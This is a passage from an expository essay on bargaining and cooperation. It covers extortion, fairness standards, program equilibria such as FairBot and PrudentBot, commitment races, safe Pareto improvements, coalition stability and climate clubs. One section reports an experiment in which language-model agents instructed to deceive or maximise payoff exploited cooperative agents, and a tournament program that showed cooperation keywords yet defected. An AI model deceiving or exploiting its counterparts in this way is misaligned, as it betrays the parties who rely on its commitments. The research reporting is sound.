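|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 3 | 3 |
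| 90% | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.63 |
| 75% | 6 | 3.5 | 2.46 |

The forgiving player does not need to know it faces an extortioner. It returns less cooperation when it receives less, so the extortioner, by making its demand, shrinks the gains it wants to take. But the player must not be too forgiving, because with these payoffs extortion becomes worthwhile again once the player overlooks more than one defection in three.

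Holding out against an extortioner thus resembles holding out against a demander that proposes terms. The unbending player does worse than a maximiser would against an extortioner that never adapts, averaging 2.08 instead of 2.25 at χ = 6, but does better if the extortioner learns. In the experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people often gave in to a computer instead of holding out.

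Unbending strategies can also protect other agents. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports simulations and mathematical analysis of populations in which agents have fixed neighbourhoods. Unbending players kept extortioners in check, however high a ratio the extortioners demanded. Unbending players do as well with unconditional cooperators as those cooperators do with each other, and they reduce only the extortioners' earnings.

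### Two honest standards of fairness

In the four-round case, the two sides are in the same position, so each should get 12 under all the main theories of bargaining. The theories give different answers when the positions differ. Suppose Anna can gain up to 10 from a deal and Ben up to 20, and that if Anna gains x, Ben gains 20 − 2x.

Nash's solution, described earlier, maximises the product of the two gains. The product x(20 − 2x) is largest when x is 5, so Anna gains 5 and Ben gains 10. Gauthier's standard gives the same answer here, because each gets half of the most they could have gained. The egalitarian solution, which the economist Ehud Kalai introduced, requires equal gains. Setting x equal to 20 − 2x gives each about 6.67.

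Both answers follow from principles that a reasonable person could hold. Nash derived his solution from four conditions:

- The agreement is Pareto-optimal.
- Two sides in identical positions get the same.
- Changing the scale on which one side's payoffs are measured makes no difference.
- Removing options that the two sides would not have chosen makes no difference.

The equal-gains rule violates the third condition. If Anna's payoffs were measured on a scale with twice as many points, she and Ben could each gain up to 20, and the rule would give each of them 10. On her old scale, Anna's gain would be 5 and Ben's would still be 10, as in Nash's solution. Ben can object that a rule of justice should not depend on the choice of units. Anna can reply that their gains are comparable, and that Nash's solution gives him twice as much only because he had more to gain.

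The fourth condition is also open to dispute. Suppose two people are dividing 10 units, but one of them cannot use more than 5. Nash's solution gives each of them 5, as it would without that limit. Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed instead that each person's gain be proportional to the most that person could get. The person with the limit would then receive 3.33 and the other 6.67.

Treutlein argues that a solution with plausible axioms can serve as a focal point, an outcome that agents may settle on because each expects the others to find it natural. He thinks Nash's solution could be one. He is wary of rescaling everyone's payoffs and maximising their sum instead, since some agents could end up worse off than with no compromise. But a focal point helps only if both sides choose the same one. If Anna insists on at least 6.67 and Ben on at least 10, they both gain nothing, even though neither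 is trying to exploit the other.

The proposals for graded refusal preserve some of the gains that would otherwise be lost. The table shows the averages each proposal would produce, leaving out the small extra penalties.

| Response to the disagreement | Anna's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse outright | 0 | 0 |
| Ben proposes 5 and 10, and Anna accepts two times in three | 3.33 | 6.67 |
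| Anna proposes equal gains, and Ben accepts three times in four | 5 | 5 |
| Each gets what the other thinks fair (Armstrong) | 5 | 6.67 |
| They toss a coin to choose between the two standards | 5.83 | 8.33 |

The coin toss is the best response for both of them, but it is easy to exploit. If Ben claimed that fairness entitled him to 15, tossing a coin between that claim and equal gains would raise his average to 10.83 and reduce Anna's to 4.58. According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong proved that no bargaining rule can both guarantee a Pareto-optimal outcome and remove every incentive to lie about one's payoffs. Yudkowsky designed his lottery to lose as little as possible while keeping the incentives sound. This loss is a version of the trade-off Stastny and colleagues described between accommodating other norms and avoiding exploitation.

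### Rules that resist threats

The two sides could avoid the dispute by finding a rule that both had reason to accept. Diffractor looked for a rule that would not reward agents for being able to hurt each other. In several standard theories, each side's share depends on an imagined contest in which it tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other side's. Under these theories, an agent that gains a new way to harm its partner can get better terms without ever using it.

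Diffractor's alternative, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), assumes that each side tries only to do well for itself. The simplest case is two agents who can transfer points to each other. A coin toss decides who moves first. The first mover chooses an action and gives the other agent just enough points to choose the response with the highest total instead of its own best reply. The second agent can then propose the best joint plan, as long as the first mover gets no less than it would have had. Each agent's ROSE value is its average result over the two possible orders.

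In one round of the running case, the first mover would defect. The other agent's best reply would be to defect too, for a payoff of 2. If it cooperated instead, the two payoffs would total 5, so the first mover could give it 2 and keep 3. But mutual cooperation produces 6, so the second agent can propose that both cooperate and that each take 3. The split is the same whichever agent moves first, so each gets 12 over four rounds.

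The ROSE value remains 12 each if one agent can also make the attack described earlier, which leaves its partner with −3 and itself with 1. If that agent moved first, it would rather defect and claim 3 than attack and end with at most 1. If it moved second, attacking would never be its best reply. Under Nash's theory of threats, by contrast, the attacker got 16 and its partner 6.

The protection is incomplete, because an agent can still gain by threatening harm that it would do only if its partner refused to give way. The amount it can extract depends on what the threat is worth to the agent itself, not on how much harm the partner would suffer.

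When the agents cannot make payments, the ROSE approach still provides a test. Each side should do at least as well as it would on average if a coin toss decided who chose the deal, with the winner limited to deals that would not make the loser walk away. In the four-round case, the winner would get 14 and the loser 9, so each side should get at least the average of 11.5. A demander that offers the other side only 9 fails this test.

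Anna and Ben would average 5 and 10 from such a toss, so her proposal of equal gains fails the test. She might fairly ask why the toss should be the standard. Some bargains also have several ROSE outcomes, and Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which to choose. The approach gives an agent good grounds for refusing terms extracted by a threat, but it helps much less when two agents disagree about fairness and nobody has made a threat.

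### Agreement without a shared ideal, and agreement without the fallback

The philosopher Michael Moehler asks what people can agree on when they share no moral ideals. According to Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Rational Choice Theory* (2016), he accepts Gauthier's late view that orthodox rational choice cannot justify Gauthier's principle of fair division, but he thinks orthodox reasoning still has a limited use. In a society with deep moral pluralism, people have no common ideal of justice from which to derive rules. They share only an overarching end, and can reason together about how to achieve it.

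Moehler holds that this minimal basis supports a different principle for dividing gains. In earlier work, he defended a version of Nash's solution that first meets each person's basic needs, then divides what is left according to bargaining power. If neither Anna nor Ben is in need, the result is 5 and 10.

Anna can accept that result and still believe in equal gains. She would see it as a rule for living with people who do not share her ideal, and 5 is better than nothing. This is an advantage over theories that require her to change her mind about fairness. But her reason for taking 5 also applies to smaller amounts. If Ben rejected Moehler's principle and would accept nothing less than 18, instrumental reasoning about that one bargain would still favor taking the remaining 1. The principle therefore works only if people adopt it before they know which disputes they will face, or back it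 up with some policy of refusal.

Defenders of another contractarian theory, called full cooperation, reject the starting point that Nash and Moehler share. Bargaining theorists in the tradition of Nash and John Harsanyi first work out what each side would get without cooperation, then build the agreement on that baseline. Defenders of full cooperation doubt that people who reason from a non-cooperative baseline can fully realise the gains from cooperation. They would choose the most egalitarian Pareto-optimal outcome as a society's basic political contract. This resembles John Rawls's theory of justice, but without his device of asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

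This theory gives the would-be cooperator a strong reply to anyone whose demands rest on a strong fallback position. The fallback shows what the parties can do to each other or without each other, and on this view that should not affect the terms on which they cooperate. In the four-round case, the theory selects 12 each and would rule out the attacker's deal of 6 and 16.

However, ignoring the fallback can leave one party with no reason to agree. Suppose Anna starts with 20 points and Ben with none, and they can make the same gains as before. The most equal Pareto-optimal outcome leaves them with 20 each, so Ben receives the entire gain and Anna receives nothing. If instead Ben could gain only 10 points without any loss to Anna, and each further point for him took half a point from her, full equality would leave her with about 16.7, so she would do better to walk away. Parties to an ordinary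 bargain can usually do that, though people founding a society may have no acceptable way to. The theory also assumes that the parties' payoffs are comparable, which Ben may sincerely deny.

Of these responses, graded refusal deals best with good-faith refusals. ROSE, Moehler's principle and full cooperation each set a standard of fairness that a sincere partner may reject. Graded refusal works even if the two sides never agree on a standard. It secures most of the gains when their standards are close and some when they are far apart. Anna does not have to decide whether Ben is honest, and he has no reason to see her refusal as an accusation.

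Random acceptance still hurts both sides when the partner is honest. When Ben proposes 5 and 10, it leaves each of them, on average, with two thirds of what they would have had if Anna had agreed. If each could tell that the other was sincere, they could toss a coin to choose between their two standards and waste nothing.

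## Whether agents can read and bind one another

Anna and Ben could settle their dispute with a coin toss if each knew that the other was sincere. Gauthier's constrained maximisers need similar knowledge to avoid being fooled, Sugden's team reasoners need assurance that others will do their part, and Yudkowsky's agents need partners that can foresee their refusals. Binmore doubts that people can read one another this well. It is more plausible for computer programs, because one program can in principle read another's code before it acts.

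### Programs that recognise their own copies

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move for the player. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) explains that Tennenholtz had both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and otherwise defects.

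In a single round of the running case, two agents that submit this program get 3 each. If one submitted anything else, the other's program would defect, and the agent that switched would get at most 2. Submitting the program is therefore each agent's best reply to the other, even without a second round or a court, so an orthodox theorist can accept this result. MacIntosh's problem about timing does not arise, since an agent cannot change its program after seeing its partner's.

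However, the equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the first copy plays. Two people who wrote such programs independently would almost never produce identical text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot and compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A CliqueBot could carry a list of other programs to cooperate with, but its programmer would have to think of them all in advance.

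Looser comparisons of text are easy to cheat. In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) recalls a tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for a phrase that meant "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament and thinks the winning program contained the words that other programs searched for but defected anyway.

### Programs that look for proofs

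A program could instead run its partner's code to find out what the partner will do. But if the partner does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever reaches a decision. Barasz and colleagues avoided this by having programs prove things about each other.

The program FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. FairBot therefore defects against an unconditional defector, since no such proof exists, and cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, since the proof is easy.

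Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although mutual defection also seems consistent with their code. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code shows that if P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

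The outcome depends on what the programs look for. Oesterheld told Filan that if they looked for proof of defection and defected on finding it, both would defect by the same argument.

Two versions of FairBot will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also do so in limited time, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for programs that check every proof up to some length and then stop, provided that length is great enough.

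FairBot gets only 3 from an unconditional cooperator when it could have had 5. PrudentBot, the other main program that Barasz and colleagues propose, therefore adds a test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner will cooperate with it and that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. (For the added test it must assume that the standard axioms are consistent. Otherwise it could not rule out that its partner might find a false proof that the defector will cooperate.)

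| Payoffs in one round (program, partner) | Unconditional defector | Unconditional cooperator | Exact copy | Own kind, written differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 and 2 | 5 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| FairBot | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| PrudentBot | 2 and 2 | 5 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

FairBot and PrudentBot also cooperate with each other, and if the axioms are sound, neither ever cooperates with a partner that defects. In terms of the earlier calculation for Gauthier's agents, q, the chance of mistaking a maximiser for a cooperator, is zero, but p, the chance of recognising another cooperator, can still be less than 1. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly slow-moving conditional cooperators. Any program of FairBot's general type that defects against an unconditional defector will fail to establish cooperation with the slowest of them.

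Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defecting against unconditional cooperators by arguing that almost anything could count as one. A cold virus could be said to cooperate with its host by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would repay it by infecting friends. Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting such partners is wise when a strategist may have written their code. The strategist might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with agents that would cooperate with the first. An agent that defects against the first program would then lose the cooperation of the second.

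No program does best against every partner, because for any program someone could write a partner that cooperates with everything except that program. Another partner might cooperate only with programs that cooperate with unconditional defectors. Against that partner, PrudentBot would get a payoff of 2, while a program that always cooperated would get 3. Barasz and colleagues do not expect such perverse partners to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory sense in which PrudentBot is the best program of its type.

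### Programs that simulate each other

Oesterheld returned to simulation and found a simple way to make it end. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its partner playing against it and copies the simulated move.

Suppose ε is 0.05. When two of these programs meet, each will probably simulate the other, which will probably run a further simulation, and so on. Every program in the chain has a one in twenty chance of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the chain. The chain averages about 20 programs, and fewer than one in a hundred chains is longer than 100. The program simulating the last one copies its cooperation, as does each program back to the start of the chain, so both players cooperate.

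Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with the outright cooperation serving as the opening move. Like tit-for-tat, the program loses a little to an unconditional defector, averaging 1.9 instead of 2 when ε is 0.05. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain longer. In the running case, a partner that cooperates gives up 2 points and gains 3(1 − ε) from the program's cooperation in return, so cooperating is its best choice when ε is below one third.

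*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs using different methods can cooperate. One proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its partner's. This is easy to prove about Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies its partner. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and Oesterheld's program copies it. Programs do not all need the same design to cooperate, which removes much of CliqueBot's fragility.

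In groups of three or more, if each program simulates two others and ε is small, the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the simulations the same sequence of random numbers, so that they stop at the same point.

The players must also share a source of random numbers to get the best results. Without one, a player, Alice, could use private random numbers to defect occasionally. The other two players would simulate her separately, and one simulation might show her defecting while the other did not. If punishing her takes both players, she may go unpunished.

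### Readable programs can still make demands

These programs can handle an agent that refuses acceptable terms, but an agent that demands more than its share can also write a readable program. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, much like the one for repeated games, which implies that many outcomes favoring one player can be program equilibria. Oesterheld gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time.

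In the running case, a demander could submit a program that cooperates 75% of the time with any program that always cooperates with it, and defects against all others. If the would-be cooperator submits a program that always cooperates with the demander's, it gets 9 over four rounds and the demander gets 14, the same scores as against the extortioner. The would-be cooperator would get only 8 with any other program, so it has no better reply even if it can read the demander's code.

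Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that in games with several cooperative outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the original problem into one of coordination or bargaining without solving it. They thought three agents would find it even harder to agree on how to divide a prize that they would lose unless a majority accepted the same split.

### The commitment race

Being able to bind oneself can make a bargaining problem worse. Suppose each side in the four-round case can either wait or commit in advance to the plan that gives it 14. If both wait, they agree on 12 each. If only one side commits, the other's best reply is to accept 9.

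| Payoffs (agent, partner) | Partner waits | Partner commits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 12 and 12 | 9 and 14 |
| Agent commits | 14 and 9 | 8 and 8 |

If each side thinks there is an even chance that the other will commit, committing is worth 11 on average and waiting is worth 10.5, so both commit and end up with 8. Committing has the higher average payoff whenever the chance that the other side will commit is below two thirds. A side can also remove the risk of both committing if it commits early enough and lets the other see that it has. Each side therefore has a reason to hurry, and this situation is called a commitment race.

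Agents that can read each other's commitments may still bind themselves to incompatible demands. An agent that has already bound itself cannot act on what it reads, and if checking takes time, both may be bound before either has seen the other's demand. Transparency may even encourage harsh demands by making them more credible. Graded refusal makes such demands unprofitable, but it deters the other agent only if that agent knows about it before committing.

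Programs that respond to each other's code can also make incompatible choices. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing.

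Although the assistants can read each other's code, their owners have to guess what the other will submit when choosing a program. Each owner may believe that the other has probably submitted a flexible program, which insists on its own favourite slot and gives way only to a program that can never give way. The best choice against a flexible program is therefore a rigid one. If both owners reason like this, they submit two rigid programs and miss the meeting.

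### Making failed bargaining less costly

A safe Pareto improvement changes what happens when two sides make incompatible demands, without preventing them from making those demands. Neither side is worse off than it would have been, and at least one may be better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil.

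Two countries each let a representative decide whether to send the army to claim a desert or hold it back for defence. If both armies claim the desert, there is war. The representatives could instead send only their leaders to make the claim, without raising armies, but a country that did this alone would be open to invasion. The two parliaments can improve matters if both tell their representatives not to raise an army and to treat a clash between leaders as being as bad as war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same demands in the same circumstances, but conflicting claims now lead to a harmless dispute between two leaders instead of a war.

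The idea is attractive mainly because the parliaments do not need to know how likely war was. The equilibrium selection problem makes it hard to predict what the representatives will do. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes the same difficulty for anyone who must choose which game a group of agents will play.

The argument needs two assumptions about the representatives. First, if one option is worse than another no matter what the opponent does, removing the worse option must not change how they play. Second, they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs.

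DiGiovanni and colleagues extend the idea to players that do have beliefs about each other and maximise their expected payoffs. Their programs can renegotiate. Each has a default way of playing and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones, and it follows these steps:

1. Check whether the partner's program can renegotiate too.
2. Work out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
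3. If both rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, play the improvement.
4. Otherwise, play the default.

In the scheduling example, suppose both rules replace any missed meeting with the third slot. If the defaults are the two rigid programs, each owner gets 1 instead of 0. If the defaults would have agreed on the first or second slot, the outcome stays the same.

The same approach can help a cooperative agent that holds out for fair terms. Suppose the only efficient deals available in the four-round case are 12 each and the two slanted plans, so every deal gives each side at least 9. One agent insists on 12 and the other insists on 14. By default, they defect in all four rounds and get 8 each. If their programs can renegotiate, they could instead cooperate in one round and defect in the other three, for 9 each.

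The agent now gets as much by refusing the slanted plan as by accepting it. Parfit's objection to such refusals depended on the agent losing a point by refusing, which it no longer does. The demander gets 9 instead of the 12 it could have had by proposing fair terms, so it is still worse off for making the demand.

It is harder to secure more than 9 each. If a failed bargain gave both sides 10, an agent that would otherwise have accepted 9 would do better to refuse. The demander would then lose the 14 it had hoped for, so it has a reason to reject such a generous rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, but that nothing higher is guaranteed. A would-be cooperator can therefore use renegotiation to avoid ending up with 8, but has no guarantee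 of getting 12.

One objection is that the improvement is safe only compared with the original defaults. An assistant that expects its partner to insist on its own slot has a reason to give way, since a poor slot is worth 1 and a missed meeting is worth nothing. Once a clash leads to the third slot, the assistant gets 1 either way, so it no longer has that reason. If it insists, its partner gets 1 instead of 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by having the representatives treat the harmless clash as if it were a war, but the parliaments must be sure that the representatives will do so.

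The parties must also be able to bind themselves to each other. If Aliceland gave up its army unconditionally, Bobbesia could invade, so each country's instructions must depend on the other's. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the programs can read each other precisely, that they can recognise a program that renegotiates, and that nobody will punish a player for being willing to renegotiate. A refuser can submit a program that doesn't renegotiate.

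Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study less demanding commitments, where others can detect a violation by watching the game. An example is disarmament, a promise not to use certain moves. These promises rely less on reading another agent's reasoning, though the agent making them still needs some reason to keep them.

There may also be several safe improvements that favour different sides. The parties then have to bargain over which to adopt, and that bargaining can fail too.

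### How far present AI systems meet the conditions

Modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on very many learned weights instead of written rules. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network. PrudentBot could not find the proofs it needs about such a partner, so it would treat a cooperative network as a defector.

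Simulation is more promising because it only requires running the partner. An agent with access to a partner's network could run a copy many times and see how it responds. But the agent would have to know that the copy is the same as the system it will face, and that the system will behave in the real encounter as it does in the simulation. Companies may also have reasons to keep their systems private.

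Alternatively, a language model could write an ordinary program to act for it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models can read and write such programs. The researchers gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not relying mainly on the names. Models made more mistakes with programs that acted partly at random.

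If the errors were equally common for cooperative and uncooperative programs, 88% accuracy would make p about 0.88 and q about 0.12. By the earlier formula, an agent would then benefit from being disposed to cooperate conditionally if roughly a third or more of its partners were cooperators. This is only a rough guide, because the test covered only how the programs would treat an unconditional cooperator. The models were also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may read code better.

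Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. The programs played ten rounds at a time, and the agents could rewrite them after seeing their opponents' previous code and the results. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation (the cooperative type), and some to deceive where it helped. All three types generally did best when paired with cooperative agents. The other two types exploited cooperative agents to some degree, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

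Access to code did not reliably favour cooperation. In a simulated evolutionary contest based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative type or the deceptive type could take over. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

The programs also inspected their opponents' code much less after the first set of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat, so their cooperation resembled the cooperation in Axelrod's tournaments more than program equilibrium.

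The experiment guaranteed that each program would receive its opponent's true code. Outside an experiment, a partner would need evidence that the program it had read controlled the agent's actions, because a program is little use as a commitment if the model that wrote it can ignore or replace it. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically, as one way to make commitments depend on what others commit to. Such a contract could bind an AI agent to a particular payment even if nobody could read the agent. The agent's partner would need to understand the contract but would not have to judge the agent's character.

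## Whether the willing can go ahead without the refusers

A contract binds only the agents that sign it. If there are two agents and one refuses, the other has nobody to sign with. With more than two, a willing agent can look for a better partner or form a smaller group without the refusers. How well this works depends mainly on whether outsiders share in what the group produces.

### Leaving, and staying out

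Suppose that in the four-round case a cooperative agent can leave a demander and look for another partner. Let f be the share of possible partners who are fair, meaning they would agree to 12 each, with the rest being demanders. Let c be the points the agent loses each time it approaches a new partner. The agent approaches 1/f partners on average to find a fair one, so it ends with an average of 12 − c/f. This is better than the 9 it would get with the demander if c is less than 3f. If half the possible partners are fair, leaving is worthwhile when each approach takes less than 1.5 points. If only one in ten is fair, the limit is 0.3.

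Turning down the 9 is then the agent's best reply, and Parfit's objection that each refusal loses the agent a point no longer applies. Easy search also weakens the demander, because few agents will take 9 if most can do better elsewhere.

Agents may also be able to stay out. In 2002, Christoph Hauert and colleagues modelled a large population from which random groups are repeatedly invited to contribute to a common pool. Each agent can contribute, take part without contributing, or stay out and receive a small fixed income. Agents tend to copy whichever behaviour is doing best.

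The four-person example illustrates the model. Each contribution of 1 produced 2.4, or 0.6 for each person. Suppose now that only participants share the 2.4, and that staying out is worth 0.5. With four participants, a contributor still gets back only 0.6 for each 1 it contributes. With two, it gets back 1.2, so contributing is its best choice whatever the other participant does.

This sets off a cycle. When most participants contribute nothing, they get close to 0, so more people stay out and take 0.5 instead. The groups that still form are small, and contributors do better in small groups. Their success draws people back in, the groups grow, and free-riding becomes profitable again. The cycle lasts if the pool more than doubles what people put in, as it does here.

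In this model, the option to leave keeps cooperation from dying out, but over a full cycle contributors and free-riders both average only 0.5, exactly what they would have got by staying out. In a group of four contributors, each would have got 1.4.

### Which groups hold together

Exit is no help when outsiders enjoy the benefits too. A country can't move to another climate, and in the original four-person example non-contributors share in every contribution. Suppose some of the four sign a single agreement, under which the members contribute only when the group gains by it. A member thinking of leaving would compare these payoffs, assuming that the others stay:

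| Members | Payoff for staying | Payoff for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The pair is stable. If one member leaves, the other stops contributing, because a lone contributor loses 0.4, and both end with nothing. An outsider has no reason to join the pair, because joining would reduce its gain from 1.2 to 0.8. A trio isn't stable, because if one member leaves, the other two still gain 0.2 each and will carry on, so the leaver benefits from their contributions without making its own. A group of four is unstable for the same reason.

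Whether an agent gains by leaving a group depends on what the others do after it leaves. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, compares two cases. In the first, three firms can form a cartel that earns each of them 12, with Ray's profits scaled to whole numbers. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver gets 16 and the others get 8 each. But the other two would get 9 each by splitting up, so they split, and the leaver also gets 9. Each firm foresees this and stays. In the second case, three agents provide a public good worth 1 to each of them. If one leaves, the other two continue, because they get 0.25 each together and nothing apart. The leaver then gets 2. Ray finds it hard to see how these three can avoid an inefficient outcome.

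Foresight of this kind can keep the group of four together. A member who leaves hopes to get 1.8, but the remaining trio will also lose a member, for the reason just given, so the first leaver gets only 1.2, less than the 1.4 from staying. Foresight doesn't protect a group of five, because the remaining four would stay together and the leaver would gain. It also doesn't help if the fourth person refuses to join from the start. The other three are then an unstable trio, one of them drops out, and the project loses two contributions because of one refuser.

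Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem for treaties, which no third party can enforce. One of his models determines the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of non-signatories jointly. The other is an infinitely repeated game between countries. He concluded from both that when many countries share the resource, treaties can do little to improve on what would happen without cooperation.

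The contribution example is far simpler than his models, but it suggests why the number of people matters. Suppose 100 people can contribute on the same terms, and each takes the others' membership as given. The stable group is still a pair. Its two contributions give the population 118 points in total, about 2% of the 5,900 it would have if everyone contributed.

Barrett's repeated game also sustains fewer agreements than the folk theorem seemed to allow, because Barrett required agreements to be renegotiation-proof, which rules out punishments that all the parties would prefer to cancel. For example, four people could threaten to stop contributing forever if anyone defected. This would deter even quite impatient people, since the discount factor δ need only be about 0.22. But after a defection, all four would do better to cancel the punishment and start again.

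The outcome in the example is worse than it needs to be because only one agreement is allowed. The two outsiders could sign a second one with each other. Each of them would then rise from 1.2 to 1.4, all four would be contributing, and nobody would gain by leaving, because a leaver's partner would stop contributing too. In this example, a hundred people could cooperate fully as fifty pairs. That depends on each contribution being worth the same however many others there are. If the second pair's contributions were worth much less than the first's, the second pair would not form. Still, small agreements have an advantage here, since each member knows that leaving would end the agreement.

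### Clauses that require a minimum number

A large group can give its members the same knowledge by agreeing that nobody has to contribute until enough have joined. Many treaties have such a minimum-participation clause. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

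If the four people require all four to join, a member who leaves gets 0 instead of 1.4, so everyone who wants the project stays, but a single refuser can stop the project. If they require only three, a group of three can go ahead without the refuser, and it is stable because anyone who leaves gets 0 instead of 0.8.

The lower threshold is therefore safer against refusers, but it tempts people who would otherwise have joined to stay out. The person left out gets 1.8, so each has a reason to be the first to announce that it will not take part, as in the commitment race. If two people do so, nobody gets anything. The clause must also be binding, because when a trio loses a member, the remaining two would gain 0.2 each by ignoring the clause and contributing anyway. A member that expects this will leave.

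Members can also pay outsiders to join. Once a binding clause holds the trio together, the fourth person would lose 0.4 by joining, while the other three would gain 1.8 together. A payment anywhere between those amounts could leave all four better off, so a demander could hold out for nearly all of the 1.8. Such payments also make it attractive to be an outsider in the first place.

### Climate clubs

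In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that agree on a carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would be a flat percentage of the goods' value, so nobody would have to work out how much carbon went into each product. He found that without sanctions on non-participants, the only stable coalitions were ones that cut emissions very little. Small trade penalties could support a large stable coalition that made deep cuts.

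Peterson writes in *Climate Club*, a policy proposal based on this modelling, that a 4% duty could secure high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 a ton. More ambitious cuts would have to wait for technology that made them cheaper. The figures come from a model of how governments weigh costs, so they might not hold for a government that objected to the club on principle.

In the four-person example, a member who leaves a group of three or four gains 0.4, and an outsider who joins a pair loses 0.4. Any penalty on outsiders above 0.4 therefore makes joining worthwhile for everyone. With a penalty of 0.5, a pair could grow to three and then to four. But the founders must be able to bear the harm that imposing the penalty does to them. A tariff also raises prices for the members' own buyers, and each founder gains only 0.2 from the pair. Imposing penalties makes sense for the founders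 only if they expect others to join as a result.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agreed that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

In a lecture reported by IIASA (2014), an international research institute for systems analysis, Nordhaus described the club as "a voluntary agreement". Yet in Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020), he blamed the failures of Kyoto and the 2015 Paris accord on their reliance on voluntary arrangements. The two statements are consistent only if "voluntary" means that a country may stay out and pay a penalty, a definition that would also make any rule enforced only by a fine voluntary.

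Gauthier's test for predators, whether one side gains by making another worse off, gives a more useful answer. An outsider gets 1.2 from the pair's contributions without doing anything. A penalty of 0.5 takes back part of that free benefit but leaves the outsider with 0.7, more than the 0 it would have had if nobody had cooperated. A penalty of 1.5 would leave it worse off than with no cooperation, and the club would resemble the raiders who sell farmers their safety. In this example, any penalty between 0.4 and 1.2 passes the test and is still large enough to work.

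An outsider can object that it never asked for the benefit, and that the tariff should be judged against ordinary trade, which it does make worse. A demander could also write rules that suit itself and penalise everyone who stays out. The case for a penalty is much stronger when the club's members accept the same burden they ask of outsiders. Even then, the penalty is a means of enforcement, and those who join because of it are not would-be cooperators.

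### What AI developers promise about their rivals

Companies that build the most capable AI systems face a similar problem. None can opt out of a catastrophe that a rival's system causes, and each fears losing ground if it slows down to be careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers also fear that slowing alone would cede the frontier to China. Several developers have published policies for handling severe risks, and some of these include clauses about what happens if others are less careful.

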